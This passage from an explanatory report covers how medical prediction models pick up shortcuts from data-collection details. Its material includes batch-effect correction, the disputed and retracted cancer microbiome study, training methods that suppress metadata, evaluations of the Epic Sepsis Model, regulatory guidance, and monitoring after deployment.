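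Suppose every cancer is in batch A and every control is in batch B. The controls average 5.0 and the cancers 6.5, so a is 5.0 and b + c is 1.5. As with the platelet hospitals, the data cannot separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the batch. The disease could even lower the measurement while batch A raises it (b = −1, c = 2.5). Collecting more samples in the same way would only make the estimate of b + c more precise. *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* describes this layout as extreme but not uncommon.

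A few samples in the "wrong" batch make it possible to estimate b, but only roughly. The table assumes 50 cancers, 50 controls and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Cancers in batches A / B | Controls in batches A / B | Standard error of b | Balanced samples needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 45 / 5 | 5 / 45 | 0.33 | 36 |
| 49 / 1 | 1 / 49 | 0.71 | 8 |
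| 50 / 0 | 0 / 50 | Cannot be estimated | None |

In the third row, the estimate depends almost entirely on one cancer and one control. A true difference of 0.5, like the protein's in the worked example, would be smaller than the standard error.

*Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* (Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig, 2015) describes two ways in which correction goes wrong on uneven data. The first is to treat the whole difference between batches as a batch effect. Suppose cancer raises a measurement by 1, there is no batch effect, and the samples are split 45 to 5 as in the table. Batch A then averages 0.8 more than batch B because it contains more cancers. Setting the two averages equal shrinks the difference between cancers and controls from 1 to 0.36.

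The second is to give the correction method the labels so that it preserves the difference between groups, and then analyse the corrected data as if there had never been batches. With the 49-to-1 split, the estimate of b has a standard error of 0.71, but the later analysis would use 0.20. By this calculation, about 58% of proteins unrelated to cancer would appear significant at the 5% level.

Including batch in the final analysis, which *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* calls a one-step method, avoids that false confidence because it does not understate the standard error. However, it cannot recover information that the study never collected, and it does not determine what value of c a developer should use for a patient from a new hospital.

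A study can measure batch effects by running some of the same samples in each batch. *Multi-omics Analysis of a Fecal Microbiota Transplantation Trial* ran 18 blood samples in both batches and used the median ratio between the paired results to adjust one batch to the other. A person's diagnosis is the same in both runs, so any consistent difference comes from the batch. This corrects for differences in laboratory processing but not for differences in how clinics drew the blood.

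*Correcting for batch effects in case-control microbiome studies* (Gibbons, Duvallet and Alm, 2018) converted each patient's value to a percentile among the controls from the same study, which requires every study to have controls. *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* started with 30 placenta samples spread too thinly across the measuring chips. To reduce the overlap between genotype and chip, the researchers later genotyped other placentas on the same chips, which increased the number of samples to 59.

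Without such information, the choice of software makes little difference. In *A cautionary tale of batch corrections on confounded microbiome community profiles*, Foxx and Rivers (2025) tested five correction methods on 345 samples of seed microbes from eight studies, none of which covered every plant species. Before correction, plant species explained 30% of the variation and study explained 43%. After three of the methods, neither explained more than 0.4%. No method removed the study effect while keeping the species effect, much as Liefaard and colleagues found with platelets. Foxx and Rivers suggest excluding studies that lack one of the groups, or including batch in the analysis.

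When batches are less closely tied to the outcome, correction can reveal a signal rather than remove one. *Extent, impact, and mitigation of batch effects in tumor biomarker studies* examined slides that each hold tissue from many patients. Before correction, patients with the highest levels of the vitamin D receptor had 0.44 times the rate of lethal disease of those with the lowest levels. After correction, the ratio was 0.19, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

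Correction can also be awkward to use in a clinic. Many methods adjust each sample relative to the others in its group, so a patient's prediction can depend on which other samples the laboratory processes with theirs. *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* calls this test-set bias.

### The cancer microbiome dispute

Processing can also add information about the diagnosis that was not in the original measurements. Researchers have argued over whether this happened in a widely cited study of microbes in tumours, *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (*Nature*, 2020). For that study, Rob Knight's group at the University of California San Diego searched sequencing data from 33 types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas for microbial DNA and RNA. The group reported distinctive microbial signatures in the tissue and blood of patients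 with most major cancers. Most of its models were 95% to 100% accurate.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, identified two problems. The first was that human DNA was mistaken for bacterial DNA. Knight's group had started with reads (short stretches of sequence) that did not match the human reference genome, but a typical sample still contained more than a million human reads. The group then compared the reads with a database that contained nearly 60,000 microbial genomes but not the human genome. Some of the microbial genomes were drafts containing human sequences labelled as bacterial, so human reads matched them.

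In 156 bladder samples, the original analysis found an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, while Gihawi's team found 36. In one tumour, the team found that 98% of the supposed *Streptococcus* reads matched human DNA.

The second problem was the normalization Knight's group used to remove batch effects. The clearest example is *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus that was the most important input for recognizing adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland.

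| | Adrenocortical cancers | All other samples |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 79 | 17,546 |
| Samples with any *Hepandensovirus* reads | 0 | 1 |
| Samples with a normalized value of 3.0789 or less | 71 | 77 |

Before normalization, the virus was useless for diagnosis. Afterwards, the rule "a value of 3.0789 or less means adrenocortical cancer" had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.004. Its AUC is 0.95 by the formula for a yes/no input.

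Gihawi's team then selected 66 groups of microbes that had no reads in any of 12,803 tumours. The raw data were all zeros, so no model could have learned anything from them. With the normalized values, models for 32 cancer types had a median sensitivity of 0.94 and median specificity of 0.90. The team concluded that the normalization had added information about cancer type to the data, but did not know exactly how.

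Knight's group rejected both criticisms in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald et al., 2024). They said that cancer type had never been an input to the normalization. They also trained separate models within each sequencing center, where there were no differences between centers to correct, and found that raw and normalized data gave equivalent AUCs. This is reasonable evidence that normalization did not create all of the models' accuracy. But the raw counts included misidentified human reads, so these results alone do not show that the models detected microbes.

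The group also reported that only about 1% of the genomes in its database contained human sequences, and that removing the affected microbes changed the models' performance little. It attributed the lower counts in the reanalysis mainly to a newer human reference genome that was not available in 2020. However, a large share of the human reads can match a small share of contaminated genomes. The group's more sensitive method also found twice as many contaminated genomes in the smaller of its two original databases. The group still found differences between cancer types after stricter filtering.

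In *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, Austin and Korem (2025), who had both signed the group's reply, offered another explanation for the shrimp virus. They showed that even a transformation that uses no labels and processes each sample separately can give an undetected microbe a value linked to the diagnosis. The centered log-ratio, a common transformation for microbiome data, adds a tiny number to every value, divides by the sample's geometric mean (a kind of average) and takes the logarithm.

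In their simulation, the typical geometric mean was 0.018 in positive samples and 0.0009 in negative ones. For a microbe with no reads in any sample, the transformed values are

positive: ln(0.000001 / 0.018) = −9.8

negative: ln(0.000001 / 0.0009) = −6.8

The "absent" microbe now separates the two groups perfectly, because its value reflects the rest of the sample. The same transformation linked three of Gihawi's four example microbes to cancer type, but not the fourth. It would also normally give each sample its own value, but 71 adrenocortical cancers had received the same one. Austin and Korem say that their work neither validates the 2020 study nor rules out leakage.

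They do show that a label-linked value for an undetected microbe does not prove leakage. But such a value doesn't make the microbe a sign of cancer. It could reflect the overall mix of microbes, or it could reflect the amount of sequencing or the number of misidentified human reads, either of which could be a shortcut.

*Nature* retracted the paper on June 26, 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), expert reviewers had examined the criticisms and the reply, and confirmed that some findings were affected and the corresponding conclusions were "no longer supported". More than a dozen other studies had used the data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of them in *Retraction Note* (2025) after failing to reproduce its results with an updated method.

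Later studies have found far fewer links. Steven Salzberg, the senior author of the 2023 critique, and his colleagues examined 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types in the same atlas. ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study, scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome* quotes him as saying they found no associations for many types. Gihawi, Wood and colleagues, in *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer*, found that only colorectal tumours, of 22 cancer types in a British dataset, were unmistakably distinct. Dohlman, Mjelle, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome*, could not distinguish microbial signatures from background in most cancer types. The last two studies used data from the same British project, so they are not fully independent.

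Some links between bacteria and cancer seem to be real. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* describes many reported associations as unreliable, but it also reports that the bacterium *Streptococcus anginosus* made oral cancer cells grow faster in the laboratory.

### Training a model to ignore metadata

The last opportunity to remove a shortcut is during training. In a common method called gradient reversal, a neural network turns each image or sample into an internal representation, which feeds two classifiers. One predicts the diagnosis and the other predicts an unwanted attribute, such as the hospital. Training improves both classifiers, but it adjusts the representation to make the hospital harder to predict. The network that produces the representation therefore minimizes

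(diagnosis error) − λ × (hospital error)

where λ sets how strongly to suppress the hospital.

This method faces the same difficulty as batch correction. If 90% of hospital A's patients have cancer and 10% of hospital B's do, and the hospitals are the same size, then guessing the hospital from the diagnosis is correct 90% of the time. A representation that contains no information about the hospital therefore cannot support a perfect diagnosis. Suppressing hospital information separately among cancer patients and among controls avoids this conflict. But if every cancer patient comes from one hospital and every control from another, the hospital does not vary within either group, so the suppression has no effect.

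Some recorded attributes carry useful information, so suppressing all of them is not always sensible. *Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) introduces FINO, a method that can encourage or suppress each attribute while adapting a general image model to a specialized field. This adaptation does not use diagnoses or any other task labels. Developers then train a small classifier on the adapted model. The team tested FINO on microscope images of proteins in cells, wildlife photographs, satellite images and chest X-rays.

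| Method | Proteins (F1) | Wildlife (F1) | Satellite (accuracy in worst group) | Chest X-rays (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with task labels | 52.6 | 43.4 | 40.5 | 0.807 |
| The same, with gradient reversal | 50.2 | 38.5 | 46.2 | not reported |
| Adaptation without labels or metadata | 60.0 | 50.0 | 48.4 | 0.811 |
| FINO | 61.2 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 0.817 |

F1 scores and accuracy are out of 100. Adding gradient reversal to ordinary training improved results for satellite images but worsened them for proteins and wildlife. FINO had the best score in every column, though much of its advantage over ordinary training came from adapting the model without labels. Metadata added only 0.006 to the AUC for chest X-rays.

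The team tried both encouraging and suppressing each of 15 attributes. For most, one option was clearly better, but either encouraging or suppressing the cell line (the type of laboratory-grown cell) in the protein images reduced performance. The team attributes this to the cell line's entanglement with the antibody that makes a protein visible. The antibody helps locate the protein, so suppressing the cell line probably also removes some useful information about the antibody. Encouraging the cell line probably ties the model to particular cell lines, which doesn't help when the test images contain others. Encouraging only the antibody worked better. It also reduced the accuracy of identifying the cell line from 87% to 75%, even though the team had not suppressed the cell line directly.

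Overlapping fields caused a different problem. Encouraging all 13 satellite attributes, several of which described location, gave a score of 48.4, no better than using no metadata. Encouraging only the region and suppressing the year gave 53.3. The team recommends grouping redundant fields and keeping one from each group before suppressing related fields.

Encouraging some attributes can bring back a shortcut. For chest X-rays, the team encouraged view position, meaning how the patient and the X-ray machine were arranged, and chose its settings by performance on held-out images from the same source as the training data. Patients who are too ill to stand often have their X-rays taken from a different direction, so view position may help predict disease partly because it reflects how ill the staff thought the patient was. Using that link would improve performance on held-out images from the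 same source, so the choice of attribute needs testing at hospitals with different X-ray routines.

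## What happens when such a model is used in care

Clinicians who use a prediction model usually see a score or an alert, not the inputs behind it. If the model depends on collection details, its scores can change when staff take samples or order tests differently, and no error message appears. Overall accuracy may hardly change, because most patients don't have the disease and the model still classifies them correctly.

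The Epic Sepsis Model shows some of these problems in real hospitals. Epic Systems, a US company that makes health-record software, released it in 2018 to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Version 1 was a form of logistic regression, and its inputs included antibiotics. Version 2, released in 2022, combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Both versions score each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes and alert staff when the score reaches a cut-off the hospital chooses. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

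### A new tube, device or ordering policy

Suppose a clinic gives a blood test for cancer to 1,000 people a month, 10 of whom have the disease. The clinic then switches to a tube that slightly lowers everyone's score. These numbers are invented.

| | Old tube | New tube |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False alarms | 20 | 5 |
| Positive results that are cancer | 29% | 44% |
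| Accuracy | 97.8% | 98.9% |

If a different collection tube lowered a cancer test's scores, staff would see fewer positive results, and a larger share of them would turn out to be cancer, so the test would seem to have improved. The missed cancers might come to light only months later. If the tube lowered every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, because the patients' ranking would stay the same. A tube that raised scores would be easier to notice, since staff would have to deal with more false alarms. A new scanner could shift an image model's scores in the same way.

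Changes in ordering policy can have a similar effect. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. If a hospital added lactate to its routine admission tests, a model that uses the order as a predictor of sepsis would give higher scores to patients nobody suspects of having it. Staff would see more false alerts. But the model would also flag more of the patients who do have sepsis, so a hospital that tracked only sensitivity would record an improvement.

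### Missing fields and new hospitals

When a field has the same value for everyone, a model that relies on it gives everyone similar scores. At the needle-biopsy clinic in the worked example, staff would see almost no positive results, and the high accuracy would hide the missed cancers.

A missing field can be harder to notice if the software fills it in. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 of the Epic model at nine hospitals in the northeastern US. Their setup treated an empty oxygen field as meaning the patient was breathing ordinary air. That is reasonable if nurses leave the field blank for patients who don't need oxygen. But if a software update stopped the field from reaching the model, patients on oxygen would seem healthier than they were, and staff would see scores that were too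 low but looked normal.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong's study therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. The team then chose a cut-off for each health system that detected 60% of the remaining cases.

| Health system | Sepsis cases excluded | Cases detected if excluded ones count as missed | Cut-off | Alerted patients who developed sepsis |
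|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 30.1% | 42% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 15.4% | 51% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 9.8% | 54% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 20.0% | 48% | 35 | 20% |

The middle column is a pessimistic calculation, since some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert. Still, the model's usefulness depends partly on how quickly a hospital can draw and process blood, and an AUC that excludes these patients does not reflect that.

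The cut-offs matter when a new hospital adopts the model. With Emory's cut-off of 37, the model would have detected fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. Emory's staff would have received many more alerts if they had used Michigan's cut-off of 14. The AUC would not reveal either mistake. The differences between sites don't prove that collection details were responsible, since Wong and colleagues also point to how ill the patients were and whether sepsis began before or after admission.

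The mix of patients can also make an overall AUC misleading. In Dutta's study, the AUC was 0.89 across all 198,494 hospital visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. The model could therefore rank many pairs correctly by separating patients who were well enough to go home from those who were not. This resembles the "AUC paradox" in the mammography data from two countries.

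Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model was less accurate at other hospitals than Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports a combined AUC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 at its own three sites. Almost none of the variation between the outside results was due to chance.

### Version 1 and the timing of alerts

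With version 1, a doctor who suspected an infection could order antibiotics, and the order could then raise the patient's score. Staff would see alerts about patients they were already treating. A standard evaluation would count such an alert as a success if it came before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had recognized sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, the first such order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

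| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the definition was met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first sign of recognition | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The Epic model's AUC may have fallen from 0.62 to 0.47 because the model relies on clinicians' decisions, but the fall could also reflect how little information is available early in a hospital stay. To separate the two explanations, the team built a simple comparison model that did not use orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09 is smaller than the Epic model's drop of 0.15, so reliance on orders may explain only the difference of 0.06.

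The team used each patient's highest score, which may also help explain why the final AUC was slightly below chance. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition after five hours, while the others typically stayed for 86 hours and so had more chances to reach a high score.

A later study found that version 1 often gave no advance warning. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston in 2023. The median lead time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun. The alert appeared at some point for 41% of the 5,433 patients with sepsis. The team reports a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert, but this leaves out patients whose alerts came at other times. Counting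 them lowers the figure to 10%. (The paper also gives a higher count of timely alerts, so the exact sensitivity is uncertain.)

The Houston team did not test why the alerts came late. Reliance on orders is one possibility, but a model that used only vital signs could also be slow to detect sepsis.

### Version 2 and clinicians' first actions

Version 2 did much better in Wong's study of 227,091 hospital visits. The team compared its performance before patients met the definition of sepsis with its performance before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

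| Health system | AUC before definition met | AUC before clinicians' first order | Median warning before definition met | Median warning before first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

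The small falls in AUC are good evidence that version 2 does not rely mainly on these orders, but it could still rely on other signs of clinicians' concern. According to Dutta and colleagues, the model's inputs still include nurses' assessments, medications and procedures, and a nurse may record more observations before a doctor orders anything.

The model was also sending alerts during Wong's study, which could have affected the results. The study used the standard definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which depends partly on orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both for a patient whose organ problems had another cause. The patient would then count as a sepsis case, and the false alert would be counted as correct. The team found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, so this probably did not happen on a large scale.

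Dutta's team avoided the problem by running version 2 without showing its scores to clinicians. The effect of excluding predictions made after a given order depended on the definition of sepsis and on which order the team chose. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the team kept only predictions made before the first lactate order. It did not fall when the team used blood cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off instead. Under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, the AUC fell slightly with either of those cut-offs.

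The choice of starting time for sepsis probably explains much of this pattern. In Dutta's version of Sepsis-3, sepsis began with the culture or the antibiotics. The main analysis had therefore already excluded most predictions made after those orders, and excluding them again could hardly change the result. The quality-reporting definition instead uses signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction, which can appear after the first orders.

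The lactate result is harder to interpret. The AUC fell, but a measure of precision that rises when a disease is more common increased from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests the analysis used a different group of patients. For example, if it included only patients who had a lactate test, sepsis would have been more common and the patients without sepsis would have been sicker. Dutta's team concludes that performance before clinical recognition did not fall significantly under any definition, which is hard to reconcile with the drop to 0.75.

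Even the time of the orders may not be when clinicians would first act. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* presented 153 clinicians with descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they suggested starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that learns to predict the Sepsis-3 time could therefore be accurate and still warn clinicians too late.

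None of these studies retrained Epic's model without clinicians' orders or changed an order while keeping the patient's other data the same. They support the concern that version 1 relied on clinical suspicion, but they don't measure how much of its performance came from a shortcut. They also give no reason to assume that version 2 relies on clinical suspicion as much as version 1 did.

### Repeated alerts

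An AUC calculated once per patient can also overstate how well a model performs for staff during a shift. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local retraining on 31,951 hospital stays. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every correct one. When they assessed hourly predictions of whether sepsis would follow within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every correct one.

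Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle's team simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early alert can suppress the later one that would have come just before sepsis began. This problem would arise even in a model with no shortcut, but it means a hospital has to evaluate the alerts its staff receive. The hourly results also depend on the chosen time window. Wong's team used a different method and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours.

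### Who bears the errors

When a model depends on collection details, its errors depend on where and how patients receive care. In the worked example, cancer patients at the needle-biopsy clinic would get falsely reassuring results, and healthy people at the surgical center would get false alarms. A health system that combined the two sites' results might see acceptable average performance despite these errors.

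Test orders could create a similar gap between groups of patients. Suppose a doctor promptly orders tests for one patient but overlooks another who is equally ill. A model that relies on test orders will raise only the first patient's score, so the overlooked patient, who needs the alert more, is less likely to get it. If doctors overlook illness more often in one group, the model will repeat that pattern.

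The sepsis studies do not show whether this happens. The Houston patients were 59% Hispanic and 26% Black, and Ostermayer and colleagues suggest that racial differences contributed to the model's poor performance there. They report how often each group had sepsis, but not how accurate the alerts were for each group. After accounting for each group's sepsis rate, Wong's team found no sign that version 2 performed unusually well or badly by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

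In Tuttle's data, using the same cut-off for everyone produced different error rates across age groups. The model missed 65% of sepsis cases in patients under 34, compared with 33% in those over 69. It wrongly flagged 32% of the older patients without sepsis and 1% of the younger ones. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, so these differences alone are not evidence of a collection shortcut.

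Comparisons like these can miss the patients such a shortcut is most likely to harm. Because Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, a patient whose sepsis nobody treated is counted as not having sepsis. If the model also gave that patient a low score, the evaluation would record a correct prediction.

### Documented harm and inferred risk

The sepsis evaluations document late alerts, missed cases and many false alarms, but do not document any injuries or deaths caused by a shortcut. Kamran and colleagues warn that false alarms could lead to unnecessary antibiotics and draw attention away from other patients, but did not measure either effect.

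Evidence about patients' outcomes is limited. Kamran's team cites a study in which the Epic model did not shorten the time to antibiotics. Dutta's team cites another in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts from the model. That study compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff may have recorded more mild cases once they paid closer attention, which would make survival seem to improve.

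The risk from changes in tubes or scanners is also largely an inference. The development studies by Xu's and Liefaard's teams show how a blood test could fail in routine use, but they don't measure how often this happens or how many patients it affects.

### Regulatory and reporting requirements

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance for companies that want to sell AI-enabled medical devices warns that a model can learn features unique to a scanner or clinical site (*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, 2025). This can happen, for example, when all the diseased cases in a dataset were imaged with the same instrument. The guidance adds that the problem is hard to find if the validation data contain it too.

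The draft recommends that companies provide:

- the names of the clinical sites and the dates of data collection
- the equipment and conditions used to acquire the data
- test data from sites that did not supply development data, with at least three geographically diverse US sites suggested as an example
- results for relevant subgroups, and an explanation if important patient characteristics are missing

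The FDA's draft guidance also covers performance monitoring after a device goes on sale. Companies can follow its recommendations or use another approach that satisfies the law. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists finalizing the guidance among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, so the guidance was still a draft in October 2026.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's final guidance on planned updates. Under such a plan, a company describes future changes to its model in advance and explains how it will test them. The plan could cover retraining for a new scanner, but it would not alert the company when a hospital changed its sample-collection tubes.

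In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document where their data came from and how they were collected, check the data for bias, account for the setting in which the system will be used, and monitor the system after sale. Most of these duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, with a second deadline in August 2028. The second deadline is for AI in regulated products, which normally include medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, also says the law will take full effect in 2028. Separate EU rules already require manufacturers to monitor medical devices after sale.

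TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline by Collins and colleagues, applies to published studies, not products. Under it, researchers should report where and when they collected their data, how and when they measured each input, and, if they examined it, how performance differed between hospitals. They should also explain how users should handle missing or poor-quality inputs. Wong's and Dutta's teams both followed the guideline. A paper can meet it and still describe a model that depends on a shortcut, because it sets standards for reporting, not performance.

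### Monitoring after deployment

Hospitals can detect many collection changes before they know which patients had the disease. The table lists practical checks. An audit such as G-AUDIT can help a hospital decide which fields to track most closely.

| What to track | How often | What a change may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples from each tube, device, site and tissue type | Weekly | New equipment or a new collection policy |
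| Missing, default and constant values in each input | Daily | A broken data connection or a change in recording |
| Typical score and alert rate for each site and collection type | Weekly | A shift in the measurements or an unsuitable cut-off |
| Time between each alert and the first related order | Monthly | Alerts that follow clinical suspicion |
| Sensitivity, false alarm rate and AUC for each site and collection type | Once there are enough confirmed cases | A loss of accuracy |

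The first three checks are faster because they don't need confirmed diagnoses. Suppose a hospital has 400 patients in a week, 20 of them with sepsis, and the model's true AUC is 0.80. Chance alone would typically shift that week's measured AUC by about 0.06, so confirming a fall to 0.70 could take several weeks. A field that becomes blank for every patient would be obvious within a day.

Dutta's team calculated the AUC every week and found no decline over almost six months. The team had enough data because the nine hospitals together had about 240 sepsis cases a week. The two smallest hospitals had only about four a week between them, less than 2% of the total. If the model had stopped working at those two, the overall AUC would barely have changed. Small hospitals need to combine several months of results or rely more on input checks and reviews of individual cases.

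When a laboratory plans to change its tubes or scanner, it can first run a paired comparison like those by Xu's team and by Hou and Huang. A tube comparison should include patients with the disease, because changing the tube can affect their scores differently from those of healthy people. If the scores shift, the hospital can keep using the old tubes or scanner until the developer has adjusted and retested the model.

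Hospitals also need a record of when they changed equipment, laboratory procedures, ordering rules, software or the model's cut-off. Without those dates, staff who notice a drop in alerts can't tell whether the patients or the data changed.
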